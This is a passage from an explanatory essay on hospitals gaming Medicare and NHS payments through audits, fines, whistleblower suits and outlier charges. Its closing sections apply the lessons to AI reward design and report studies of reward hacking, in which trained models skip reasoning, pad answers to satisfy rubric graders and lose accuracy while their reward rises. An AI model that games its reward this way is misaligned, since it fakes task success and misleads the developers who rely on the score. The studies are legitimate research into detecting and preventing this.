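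The rule also created a threshold that hospitals could game. They could record patients who arrived after midnight as having arrived before it, but Shi found no unusual increase in recorded arrivals in the hour before midnight. Staff log the time as soon as the patient walks in, which makes it hard to change later. MedPAC worried that hospitals would instead keep patients past the second midnight, as long-term care hospitals had kept them until the "magic day". Shi could not see the length of the whole visit, but longer stays would be expected to add charges and procedures, and patients who arrived after midnight did not have more of either once the rule began. MedPAC recommended withdrawing the rule anyway.

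Shi's study is mainly about unnecessary admissions, and claims for these can be accurate in every code. Only about 5% of the audits led to partial repayment, the usual result when a hospital has used too expensive a code for a justified stay. But Shi found that hospitals with more audits recorded fewer diagnoses per admission, even though the patients they still admitted were presumably sicker. This suggests that the audits also discouraged some upcoding, though hospitals might also have stopped recording some real illnesses because they feared a challenge.

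### Errors in both directions in England

The English audits checked codes directly, covering about 50,000 episodes worth more than £72 million in 2007/08. The table's 2007/08 figures come from *Audit finds no proof of coding gaming* by the British HFMA, a separate body from the American association of the same name. The 2008/09 figures come from Russell (2009), and the 2012/13 figures come from the Audit Commission's *Payment by Results Data Assurance Framework*.

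| Year | Average error rate in price | Range across trusts | Net effect on payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007/08 | 9.4% | 0.3% to 52% | Close to zero |
| 2008/09 | 8% | 1% to 40% | 0.1% |
| 2012/13 | 8.0% | 0% to 49% | 0.3% in purchasers' favour |

The last row is not comparable with the first. By 2012/13, local purchasers chose which trusts and services to audit, often because they suspected a problem, and some samples had only about 40 episodes. The error rate for all hospital stays may well have been lower than 8.0%. HFMA's *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain* reports that the share of wrong diagnosis and procedure codes fell from 16% in 2007 to 11% by 2009/10, which is some further evidence of improvement. But auditors looked at different areas in different years, and there were no unaudited trusts to compare with.

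The Audit Commission concluded that there was no real evidence of systematic gaming. Gaming would produce errors in the hospital's favour, but in 2007/08 errors worth about 5% of the sample fell in both directions and almost cancelled out, so most were probably careless. Peskett and colleagues attribute 83% of errors to the coders themselves. Other causes included poor notes and doctors who took little interest in coding.

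However, careless errors don't necessarily cancel out. Coders often left out an accompanying illness, which usually lowers the price. In one case, a coder omitted a patient's Parkinson's disease, and the trust charged £2,050 for a stay that should have cost £3,336. If carelessness alone would have left hospitals underpaid by 1%, a net error of zero would be consistent with upcoding worth 1%. The audits are good evidence against large-scale upcoding, but they can't rule out a modest amount.

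In early 2006, before the national audits, the NHS Alliance reported that 30% of the primary care trusts it had surveyed claimed to have "concrete evidence" that hospitals were gaming the system. Primary care trusts were the local bodies that then bought hospital care. Digital Health's *‘Upcoding’ a hazard as PbR pressure grows* (2006) also quotes the head of a coders' association, who said that managers were under pressure to record activity the evidence didn't support, though most resisted. She described hospitals admitting patients close to the four-hour limit to "virtual wards" that did not exist.

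The purchasers paid the bills, so they had an interest in finding overcharging. But they and the auditors could both have been right, because they were partly looking for different things. Coding a stay again from the notes shows whether the code matches the notes, but not whether the patient needed to be admitted. An unnecessary admission just before the four-hour deadline could therefore pass the audit if it was coded correctly. Shi's study has the opposite limitation, because it covers whether patients needed to be admitted but not whether the codes matched the notes.

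A national average can also hide local overcharging. A purchaser whose hospital overcharges by 5% doesn't benefit when a hospital elsewhere undercharges by the same amount. In 2007/08, errors had a significant financial effect at a small number of trusts. In the 2012/13 sample of outpatient visits, purchasers paid 1.4% too much overall.

### Auditors who earn a commission

Medicare had traditionally paid its contractors a fixed annual budget, but Congress required it to pay recovery auditors a commission on the errors they corrected. Critics blamed the commission for encouraging aggressive denials, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). A commission lets Medicare pay for many more audits without asking Congress for money. Unlike a fixed budget, it also gives auditors a reason to look hard for errors.

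A commission on denied claims gives an audit firm a reason to deny doubtful ones. Suppose a firm earns 10% of a $5,000 payment if it denies the claim, and there is a one-in-four chance that the hospital will appeal and win. GAO's *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting* explains that in Medicare's pilot programme, the firm kept its fee even if it lost the appeal. It would therefore earn $500 by denying the claim and nothing by approving it. The national programme made firms return the fee after a successful appeal, which reduces the average value of a denial to $375, still more than the firm would earn by approving the claim. To remove the incentive to deny in this example, Medicare would also have to fine the firm $1,500 for each reversal. MedPAC proposed a milder penalty, in which a firm's commission would depend partly on how often hospitals got its decisions overturned.

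The firms also earn a commission on underpayments they find, which makes them less one-sided. But if hospitals stop making unnecessary admissions, Medicare saves money and the firms lose business, so commissions give them no reason to explain to hospitals how to avoid errors.

Shi compared commission-paid auditors only with one another, so her results don't show whether auditors on a fixed budget would have deterred as many admissions. Hospitals presumably respond to the chance of losing a payment, however the auditor is paid. A payer could use commission-paid firms to find errors and fixed-budget auditors to estimate error rates, because a bias towards denial would do the most damage in those estimates.

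### Appeals and wrongly denied claims

Two estimates of how often the recovery auditors were wrong differ widely. CMS has an independent contractor check a random sample of claims on which the auditors found errors, and in 2016 the contractor agreed with each audit firm at least 91% of the time. Yet 41.9% of appeal decisions that year favoured the provider.

Both figures can be correct because hospitals choose which denials to appeal. If 9 of every 100 denials are wrong and hospitals appeal 20, including all 9, they will win 45% of their appeals. Hospitals also win some cases by supplying documents that the auditor never saw. And judges don't have to follow all the CMS guidance that binds the auditors.

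Some of the disagreement came from the judges. An earlier government review of 66 of them found that individual judges decided anywhere from 18% to 85% of their appeals for the provider, even though cases were assigned at random. When judges differ this much, the rule itself is probably unclear, and neither appeals nor a second reviewer can establish exactly how many denials were mistaken. CMS's accuracy check covers only claims on which the auditors found an error, so it doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

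A wrong denial could cost a hospital the whole inpatient payment, and CMS estimated that 75% of the admissions that auditors denied were too old for the hospital to bill again as outpatient care. Appealing took staff time, and the average wait for a judge's decision rose from 120 days in 2011 to 547 in 2015, by which time the backlog had passed 800,000 cases. The offer to return 68% of the money was an attempt to clear that backlog. But a flat settlement pays the same share however strong a hospital's case is, so it overpays hospitals that would have lost their appeals and underpays those that would have won.

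### What happened after the audits were cut back

Medicare paused most audits of inpatient stays in 2014, after hospitals complained. LaPointe reported that the net amount recovery auditors returned to Medicare fell by 91% in a year, from about $1.6 billion to $142 million. When reviews resumed, auditors could usually look back only six months, instead of three years, to question whether a patient should have been an inpatient. The programme has remained much smaller since then, and in fiscal year 2024 the auditors recovered $382 million, mostly from outpatient claims.

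Admissions did not clearly rebound. Each extra point of auditing in 2011 was still associated with 1.9% fewer admissions in 2015, although by then the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Short stays were about 2% lower, roughly half the 2012 effect. Shi suggests that hospitals kept the software and procedures they had paid for. If so, a payer could audit intensively for a few years and then scale back.

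The hospitals may also have expected the auditors to return. Medicare called the pause temporary, and under the rules at the time an admission in 2014 could still have been audited in 2017. In the midnight comparison, admissions of patients who arrived before midnight appeared to rise when the two-midnight rule gave hospitals a fairly firm promise that they would not be audited for certain patients, which suggests that the expectation of audits mattered. It may therefore be safer to audit fewer records than to announce which ones are exempt.

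England also reduced its audits. They covered more than 90% of acute trusts in 2012/13, but the plan for the following year included coding audits at only 50 trusts. A payer may cut audits because they recover little money, but if it also stops checking a random sample, it can no longer tell whether coding has become worse.

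## Taking money back: repayment, fines and lawsuits

Catching false claims deters a hospital only if it ends up worse off than if it had been honest. A clawback, which recovers money that a later check finds was not due, is a weak deterrent without a fine, because the hospital keeps what it gained from false claims that nobody checked. Most of Medicare's recovery audits impose no fine.

### When repayment deters

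Suppose a false entry gains a hospital an amount G. The payer catches it with probability q, and then demands G back plus a fine of f times G. On average the hospital makes:

G − q × (1 + f) × G = G × [1 − q × (1 + f)]

Misreporting therefore pays whenever q × (1 + f) is below one, however large or small the gain.

If auditors check 4% of admissions, as Medicare's did at their peak, and a check always exposes a false entry, q is 0.04. With no fine, a false entry worth $1,000 earns the hospital $960 on average. To make it unprofitable, 1 + f must be at least 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25, so the fine must be at least 24 times the gain. American law allows much less in most cases. Under the False Claims Act, the main civil law against overbilling the federal government, the government can recover up to three times the false claims (Leder-Luis 2023, *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*).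 Triple repayment means that f is 2, which deters only if the chance of being caught is at least a third.

In *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, Leder-Luis and Malani (2025) blame fraud partly on expected penalties that are too low. The federal government recovers a little over $5 billion a year through anti-fraud enforcement, while its health programmes made more than $100 billion of improper payments in 2023. Many of those payments were mistakes or lacked paperwork, so these figures can't be used to calculate the share of fraud that goes unpunished. But the gap is so wide that the average false claim is probably profitable.

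Very large fines would close the gap, but they would also punish hospitals for honest mistakes. If a hospital accidentally overcharges by $1,000 on 100 claims and undercharges by $1,000 on another 100, auditors who check 4% of claims will find about four of each. With a fine of 24 times the gain, the hospital would pay about $100,000 for the overcharges, including repayment, and get about $4,000 back for the undercharges, even though its errors had cancelled out.

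Medicare made repayment a penalty by reclaiming the whole payment for a rejected admission, which often left the hospital with nothing. Suppose Medicare pays $6,000 for a short admission and $3,000 for observation. If the hospital gives the same care either way, it gains $3,000 by admitting the patient. An auditor who takes back only that $3,000 leaves the hospital no worse off than if it had billed correctly, so no audit rate below 100% would deter it. Taking back all $6,000 reclaims the gain and adds the equivalent of a $3,000 fine.

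Denial deters admission even more when the admission involves extra care. If an additional night costs the hospital $2,000, its extra profit from admitting is only $1,000. Admitting stops being worthwhile when the chance of denial reaches the extra profit divided by the amount the auditor takes back.

| | Auditor takes back the $3,000 difference | Auditor takes back the full $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
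| Same care either way | 100% | 50% |
| Admission costs $2,000 more to provide | 33% | 17% |

An audit rate of 4% is below all of these, but auditors concentrated on short stays. If all their checks had fallen on a quarter of admissions, each of those admissions would have had a 16% chance of being checked. This may partly explain why the audits prevented so many short admissions without formal fines. The drawback is that a hospital that honestly misjudged a patient gets nothing for care the patient needed in some form.

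### Pneumonia coding in the 1990s

Medicare paid about $2,000 more for a patient with a complicated respiratory infection than for one with ordinary pneumonia, and the two are often hard to tell apart. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, measured how often hospitals chose the most expensive category for such patients. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of patients placed in that category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained non-profit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit, and 37 points at those that had converted to for-profit ownership. At a hospital with 200 of these patients a year, a 37-point rise would move 74 of them into the higher-paid category and bring in about $148,000 more a year.

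Some of the increase may have been legitimate. The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012) points out that Medicare expected some growth in coding when it introduced DRGs, because hospitals had kept poor records. Better records could explain a general rise, but they don't easily explain why it depended so much on ownership, unless for-profit hospitals also improved their records much faster. Ownership wasn't the only influence. Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that non-profit hospitals in areas dominated by for-profit ones upcoded almost as much as their neighbours.

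After 1996, use of the expensive category fell significantly. Silverman and Skinner attribute this to bad publicity and lawsuits. In 1997 the New York Times and the government were investigating how the hospital chain Columbia/HCA coded pneumonia. In 2000 the company, by then called HCA, agreed to pay more than $840 million over its billing. The fall began years before that payment, so if punishment caused it, hospitals must have been responding to the prospect of being punished.

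There are other possible explanations. Becker, Kessler and McClellan note in *Detecting Medicare Abuse* (2004) that the government issued hospital coding guidelines at about the same time, so some coders may have learned that they had been using the wrong category. Hospitals could also have moved their upcoding to illnesses that reporters weren't asking about, or become so cautious that they stopped coding real complicated infections. Because the publicity reached every hospital at once, there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

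Becker and colleagues instead compared states that spent different amounts on investigating Medicaid fraud. They followed a 20% sample of older Medicare patients who went into hospital between 1994 and 1998 with any of six illnesses prone to abuse. Where enforcement increased, Medicare bills fell for certain types of patients and hospitals, and the patients' health did not suffer. The link is indirect because the spending targeted Medicaid rather than Medicare, though the same federal office oversaw anti-fraud work in both. States with more fraud probably also spent more on fighting it, which would make enforcement look less effective than it was.

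### Lawsuits over needless admissions

Stronger evidence comes from lawsuits that accused hospital chains of admitting emergency patients who could have gone home or stayed under observation. Penn LDI's *For Profit Hospitals Admit at Higher Rates From Emergency Departments Than Nonprofits* reports that insurers pay up to $7,000 more for an inpatient. The evidence against the chains included claims that their software made admitting a patient easier than discharging one, and that managers pressured or fired doctors who missed admission targets. The Department of Justice's *United States Intervenes in False Claims Act Lawsuit Against Prime Healthcare Services* describes an allegation that Prime's founder personally directed this pressure.

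Howard and Leder-Luis (2026), in *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, studied the effect of such suits using all traditional Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019. Their staggered design relies on the suits reaching different chains at different times. For each chain, they compared the change in its admission rate after the suit with the change over the same years at hospitals that had followed a similar trend but faced no enforcement. A national event that reduced admissions would show up in both groups and would be unlikely to coincide with every suit.

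The suits reduced admission rates by 3.6 percentage points without raising death rates, and Medicare saved an estimated $1.3 billion over five years. Leder-Luis (2026) gives more detail in *Fighting Health Care Fraud*, a talk at the US health department. The study covered 238 million emergency visits, and the government recovered $476 million from eight hospital systems with 205 hospitals. The admission rate fell by 9.7% relative to its earlier level, which implies that these hospitals had been admitting about 37% of emergency patients. Medicare's spending on each patient over the next 90 days fell by $380. This is a better measure of savings than inpatient payments alone because it includes care the patient received elsewhere afterwards.

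Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.13 points. Return visits to emergency departments rose by 3.4%, which Leder-Luis attributes to the drop in admissions, since patients on a ward can't come back to the emergency department and fewer admissions leave more people able to return. This is plausible, but sending a few patients home too soon could produce the same increase. The fall in deaths makes serious harm on a large scale unlikely.

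The government chose its targets because they admitted so many patients, so their admissions had the most room to fall. Recovery audits and the two-midnight rule began during the same years and may have affected these hospitals more than the comparison hospitals. The suits came at different times, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Leder-Luis also now helps run a White House anti-fraud task force, so he has an interest in enforcement working. Still, this is the best evidence that lawsuits can change how hospitals treat patients as well as how they fill in claims.

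### Outlier payments and the 2003 rule

In the outlier-payment episode, hospitals obtained billions of dollars mainly by raising their list prices. Medicare's fixed price per stay would leave a hospital with a huge loss on an exceptionally expensive patient, so Medicare adds an "outlier" payment for such cases. Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny (2024), in *Turbocharging Profits?*, explain how it works:

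outlier payment = 80% × (estimated cost − DRG payment − threshold)

With a DRG payment of $10,000 and a threshold of $20,000, Medicare pays 80% of any cost above $30,000.

Medicare couldn't observe what a patient's care cost, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the total list price of everything the patient received by the hospital's cost-to-charge ratio, which is its total costs divided by its total list prices. The ratio typically came from accounts three or four years old, because Medicare was slow to finalise them. Hospitals were largely free to set their list prices, however far from costs. The table follows a hypothetical patient whose care actually costs $40,000 throughout.

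| | Bill at list prices | Ratio used | Estimated cost | Outlier payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price rise | $100,000 | 0.4 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Prices doubled, old ratio | $200,000 | 0.4 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Ratio brought up to date | $200,000 | 0.2 | $40,000 | $8,000 |

A hospital could keep receiving the extra $32,000 per patient only until the ratio caught up, unless it continued to raise its prices. The most aggressive hospitals could raise prices so much that their ratios fell extremely far below the national average. Medicare then assumed the figures were errors and substituted the much higher average for similar hospitals in the state.

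People commenting on a 1988 rule warned that hospitals might raise their charges to collect more outlier money, ten years before hospitals did so, according to Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny's 2025 appendix to the paper. Medicare replied that the ratio would eventually adjust, that other insurers would resist higher prices, that Medicare could raise the threshold, and that outlier payments were too small to be worth the trouble. The last point stopped being true when Congress cut Medicare's other hospital payments in 1997 and hospitals began looking for ways to replace the income.

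When outlier spending rose above its target, Medicare raised the threshold, from $9,700 in 1997 to $33,560 in 2003. This mostly hurt hospitals that had not inflated their prices. At the 2003 threshold, the honest hospital in the example gets no outlier payment for its $40,000 patient, while the hospital that doubled its prices still gets $29,152.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the hospitals responsible by recalculating outlier payments with each hospital's patients and the payment formula held fixed, so that only list prices could change the result. They flagged the 180 hospitals that were in the top tenth for growth in both list prices and recalculated payments. Of the 33 accused hospitals that they could identify individually from court documents and press releases, 26 were on their list. They estimated the excess payments at more than $3 billion between 1998 and 2003, a figure they consider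 conservative.

In October 2002 a financial analyst pointed out how much the for-profit chain Tenet depended on outlier payments, and at about the same time a whistleblower sued. Medicare changed its rules in August and October 2003. It began using more recent accounts for the ratio, and it gave itself the power to recalculate outlier payments later and recover any excess. In the example, Medicare might first pay $40,000, then find from the final accounts that the ratio was 0.2, and take back $32,000.

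In the deterrence condition, settling up later makes q equal to one for every hospital whose payments Medicare recomputes, so Medicare doesn't need to fine the hospital or prove that it meant to cheat. But the hospital has the use of the money in the meantime, so the payer needs to charge interest, and the final accounts have to be harder to manipulate than list prices. At the most extreme hospital in Gupta and colleagues' data, a non-profit in New Jersey, the share of patients who qualified for an outlier payment fell from 22.0% in 2003 to 6.6% in 2004. The newer ratios and the threat of later recovery took effect together, so their effects can't be separated.

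Recovering money already paid was harder. Leder-Luis counts $923 million in settlements over outlier payments, of which Tenet paid $788 million in 2006 without admitting guilt. That total is about 31% of the $3 billion, even though the law allowed triple repayment. Hospitals had argued that they followed a badly designed rule and did not commit fraud, and the government sued mainly where a whistleblower could supply evidence.

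By then much of the money had also gone. Non-profit hospitals had spent most of it on running costs, and deaths among their emergency patients fell by about 3%. For-profit hospitals had kept none of it. Gupta and colleagues estimate that roughly a billion dollars went to executives and shareholders, and they found no improvement in death rates at those hospitals. When a company settles years later, whoever owns it at the time bears the loss. The government has occasionally pursued executives personally. For example, the Department of Justice announced that the former head of the hospital chain HMA had settled allegations over needless admissions.

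### Whistleblower suits

An auditor sees the claim and the notes, but a hospital's employees may know why the notes were written that way. Since 1986 the False Claims Act has let such employees sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, usually 15% to 25% if the government joins the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. NBER's *Assessing the Impact of The False Claims Act on Healthcare Delivery* counts more than 7,000 healthcare suits, which have recovered over $32 billion.

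A whistleblower who cares only about money will sue if the chance of winning times their share of the recovery exceeds the cost of suing. In Leder-Luis's data, 35.7% of healthcare suits recovered anything, and the median settlement was $1.5 million. With a 20% share, such a case is worth about 0.357 × 0.2 × $1.5 million = $107,000 on average to the whistleblower and their lawyer. There are no good figures for what these suits cost, but the median malpractice suit cost about $122,000 in a 2013 survey that Leder-Luis cites. Ordinary cases may therefore be barely worth bringing, and many small frauds probably escape this kind of enforcement. Because the reward depends only on past losses, whistleblowers also have little reason to sue over a small fraud, even if it would continue for decades.

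Leder-Luis estimated how much fraud the suits prevented by examining the four largest groups of cases he could trace in Medicare's data. For each group, he combined other kinds of spending, or spending at other hospitals, into a comparison that had grown in the same way before the suit. Fraud often makes spending grow unusually fast, and few other kinds of spending grow that fast in the same years, so he shifted the comparison series in time where necessary. He estimated the saving as the gap between actual spending and the comparison over the five years after the suit.

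| Type of case | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier payments | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Needless overnight stays for spine surgery | $214 million | $281 million |
| Needless admissions | $172 million | $1.2 billion |

The estimated savings total $18.9 billion, compared with $1.9 billion in settlements. But nearly all of the savings come from outlier payments, and Medicare rewrote the rule for those payments within a year of the first suit. The suit helped expose the problem, but the new rule would have cut payments even at hospitals that had no fear of being sued. The estimate also assumes that outlier spending would otherwise have kept rising. When Leder-Luis assumed that spending in all four areas would have stayed flat, the total savings fell to $5.6 billion. Without the outlier cases,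 the main estimate is about $1.5 billion saved, compared with just under $1 billion in settlements. This is still a good return, since all healthcare whistleblower suits cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018. But these are the largest successful cases, so the average suit presumably saves much less.

Lawsuits also recover money only if the defendant can pay. In his 2026 talk, Leder-Luis described ambulance companies that billed Medicare for taking patients to dialysis when they could have travelled safely by other means. More than 3,000 firms were involved, and the government prosecuted about 100 of them. Some owned little more than an ambulance, and some closed and reopened under a relative's name. Civil suits had no effect on this spending, and criminal cases reduced it by about 20%. Requiring a doctor to confirm the medical need before Medicare paid cut it by 68%.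 Hospitals are better targets for lawsuits because they have buildings and can't easily disappear, but refusing improper payments before they are made avoids having to recover them from anyone.

### Lenient enforcement

Regulators may hesitate to punish a hospital that a community depends on. Heese, Krishnan and Moers (2015), in *Regulator Leniency and Mispricing in Beneficent Nonprofits*, studied non-profit hospitals in California. Between 1996 and 1998, the hospitals that gave more charity care and trained more doctors upcoded about as much as the others but had fewer False Claims Act convictions for upcoding. From 1999 to 2007, once hospitals could see whom the government had punished, these hospitals upcoded more than the rest.

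Heese and colleagues conclude that the charitable hospitals noticed the leniency and took advantage of it, as the deterrence condition predicts when a hospital learns that its own q is low. But the 1997 budget cuts, which began to take effect in 1998, fell most heavily on teaching hospitals and those with many poor patients. These are largely the same hospitals as the charitable ones, so they may have upcoded more because they were short of money, regardless of how strict regulators were.

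Tolerating upcoding is a poor way to fund charity care, because the hospital most willing to misreport receives the most money and its records become less reliable for every other purpose. But if upcoding pays for treating uninsured patients, punishing it could close services that nobody else will provide, and the way non-profit hospitals spent their outlier money suggests that patients do get some of the benefit. A payer that wants to support such hospitals can give them a grant and enforce the coding rules as usual.

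### The costs of stricter penalties

The median healthcare whistleblower suit takes 2.6 years from filing to closure, and the suits over spine surgery produced settlements for ten years after the first one. Meanwhile, the hospital may not know it has done anything wrong, because whistleblowers file suits in secret to give the government time to investigate.

Lawsuits also cost innocent hospitals money. Nearly two-thirds of healthcare suits recover no money, but the defendants still have to pay their lawyers. Some innocent hospitals settle to avoid the expense and bad publicity, so a settlement doesn't prove that a hospital cheated. Leder-Luis (2019), in *Whistleblowers, The False Claims Act, and the Behavior of Healthcare Providers*, quotes the US Chamber of Commerce making this complaint to the Supreme Court. He also points out that a settlement can help other hospitals by clarifying a vague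 rule.

Doctors who fear a lawsuit might withhold care that patients need, such as an admission that would be hard to justify afterwards. The available evidence is mostly reassuring. Besides the findings on admissions, Leder-Luis found that doctors chose their patients better after the spine-surgery suits. Patients whom his model predicted would do badly became 7% less likely to have the operation, and those likely to benefit became 7% more likely to have it. But both cases involved treatment that hospitals had been overusing. Similar suits over treatment that hospitals already underuse could do more harm.

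Heavier penalties can also lead hospitals to hide misreporting better, as may happen when they report their own infections. Becker and colleagues note that audits miss any false claim that the medical notes support, even if the notes are false too. Suppose a hospital gains $2,000 by upcoding a patient, and the payer catches 20% of cases. Altering the notes as well costs the hospital $1,200 in time and risk, and lowers the chance of being caught to 2%. The table shows the hospital's average profit.

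| | Triple repayment | Tenfold repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Upcode only | $800 | −$2,000 |
| Upcode and alter the notes | $680 | $400 |

Under triple repayment, the hospital upcodes but doesn't change the notes, so an auditor can still find the error. Under tenfold repayment, the hospital gains by falsifying the notes too. Audits would then find fewer errors, and the payer might think the penalty had worked. Before raising fines, the payer therefore needs evidence that the hospital can't rewrite, such as laboratory results or testimony from staff.

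Penalties also affect whether a hospital reports past errors it discovers. Suppose it finds a $1,000 overcharge, has a 4% chance of being caught, and would have to repay 25 times the gain. Keeping quiet costs $1,000 on average. If the payer applies the same penalty to errors that hospitals report themselves, reporting costs $25,000 and almost no hospital would do it. If the payer asks for only the $1,000 back, reporting costs the same as keeping quiet does on average, and it removes the risk of a $25,000 bill.

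## Building AI rewards from several signals and correcting known biases

Developers designing a reward for an AI model make much the same choices as Medicare: what to count, who grades it, how to combine the grades, and how the reward should rise with the score. They can test these choices more cleanly, because they can train two copies of a model that differ only in the reward, while Medicare can't run the same hospital under two payment schemes with everything else held equal. Most experiments have used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so they are better evidence of how a reward fails than of how badly it would fail in the best current systems.

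### Adding signals together

A composite reward adds up several signals, each with its own weight, and may subtract penalties:

reward = (weight 1 × signal 1) + (weight 2 × signal 2) + … − penalties

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer medical questions correctly. The reward gives a weight of 0.7 to correctness and 0.3 to covering a list of expected topics. Coverage is easier for the model to improve.

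| | Correct answers | Topics covered | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 80% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Later in training | 70% | 100% | 0.79 |

The model has learned to mention every topic. Its longer answers contain more claims, some of them wrong, so it gives fewer correct answers while its reward rises. At these weights, the extra topics add 0.18 to the reward, enough to offset a fall in correctness of almost 26 points. A weight above 0.86 on correctness would keep the model from gaining reward this way, but to choose that weight the developer would have to know beforehand how many errors the extra topics bring.

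The lesson about average scores carries over to models because a hospital paid on an average has the same reason to give everyone smoking advice and leave the antibiotics late. The economists' explanation for neglect applies only loosely, since it depends on hospital staff having limited hours. A model has no working day to divide and can often improve on two signals at once. It gets worse on one signal when a change in its text that improves the other also harms that one.

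### Penalties for two named shortcuts

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried a composite on multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. They told the models to write their reasoning in one marked section and the answer letter in another. A grader that checks only the letter can't tell sound reasoning from a made-up argument, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey, and earlier work had found models taking two shortcuts. Some stated the answer without any reasoning, and others ignored the required format. The new reward penalized both:

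reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × format penalty

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. To calculate the answer penalty, a program measures how similar the reasoning is to phrases such as "the correct answer is" and deducts the similarity score if it exceeds a threshold. The format penalty is a fixed deduction for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

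They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 questions, then tested each on 200 questions from the same source and 200 health questions from a broader test.

| Model | Correct, same source | Shortcuts, same source | Correct, broader test | Shortcuts, broader test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, trained without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
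| Llama, trained with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, original | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, trained without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, trained with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties clearly reduced Qwen's shortcuts. Llama's fall from 11% to 6% is a difference of 10 answers out of 200, which could be chance, and Llama did slightly worse on both counts on the broader test. Some of Qwen's gain in accuracy probably came from better formatting. The original model got 10% right on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%, presumably because it often failed to give an answer in a readable form.

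The larger limit is that the experiment covers only two shortcuts and counts them with the same detectors that set the penalties. A model could give away the answer in words not on the list, or write plausible reasoning unrelated to its choice, and still appear to have stopped gaming the reward. Fifteen human judges preferred the penalized Llama's responses to the original model's, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. A payer would make the same mistake if it penalized one billing code and then measured gaming by how often hospitals used that code.

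### What a rubric counts

For open-ended questions, a developer can write the composite out as a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. An AI grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the usual reward is a weighted share:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. One AI grader set the reward during training, and three leading models from different companies regraded the answers afterward. The researchers tracked how often all three rejected a criterion that the training grader had newly marked as met.

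With a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. With the weak grader, the share rose about as much when the model being trained had 14 or 32 billion parameters, so a larger model didn't solve the problem, at least within this range.

Even the stronger grader could judge answers only by the rubric it had. When the three leading models judged medical answers by the rubric, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

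The rubrics' weights may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true, or that something is absent, carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second.

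Medicare's readmission measure has a similar gap, because patients who return for observation don't count. The mechanism carries over to AI training, since a model loses no reward by getting worse in a way the reward omits. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence on the cause is a correlation, and they didn't retrain the model with more weight on errors. The judges that worked without the rubric were also AI models, and they rated conciseness explicitly, which may have counted against long answers but doesn't easily explain why they rated the answers less accurate.

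### Weighted and all-required scoring

A rubric could instead reward an answer only when it meets every criterion, as England's hip-fracture tariff rewards hospitals. None of these studies trained the same model under both rules, so they don't show how the two compare.

The closest evidence concerns single criteria that contain several requirements, such as naming a drug and its dose. Mahmoud and colleagues told the graders to credit such a criterion only if the answer met every part, but the graders did not always follow this rule. Of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria the researchers classified, 36.0% were cases where the answer had met only some of the parts.

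All-required scoring can also increase a model's gain from a grading error, just as it can increase a hospital's gain from a false entry in its records, so this part of the hospital argument should apply to AI training. If an answer meets four of five equally weighted criteria, wrongly accepting the fifth raises the reward by 1 under all-required scoring, compared with 0.2 with partial credit.

An all-or-nothing reward causes a problem in AI training that hospitals don't have. Many training algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. Suppose a model meets each of five criteria 40% of the time, independently. Only about 1% of its answers will meet all five, so in a group of eight there is a 92% chance that none will. All eight then score zero, and the model learns nothing from them. A weighted reward would still distinguish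 an answer that meets three criteria from one that meets two.

Other proposals change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric's defects before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria during training, which resembles a payer hiding the weights from hospitals. The resemblance is probably superficial, because hiding the weights works on a hospital that dislikes risk, while a training algorithm maximizes average reward. If the criteria have equal weights and the subsets have a fixed size, the average score over many random subsets equals the full rubric's score. If dropping criteria helps, it must be for another reason, perhaps because a trick that satisfies a few particular criteria earns reward less consistently.

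Developers could settle some of these questions by planting a known bias in the grader and checking whether the model learns to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers could use it to compare weighted and all-required rewards.

### Why several graders share mistakes

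A developer who doesn't trust a single reward model can use an ensemble, in which several models score each answer and the reward is the average, the median or a more cautious combination of their scores. If one model gives an off-topic reply a high score, the others should pull the combined score down.

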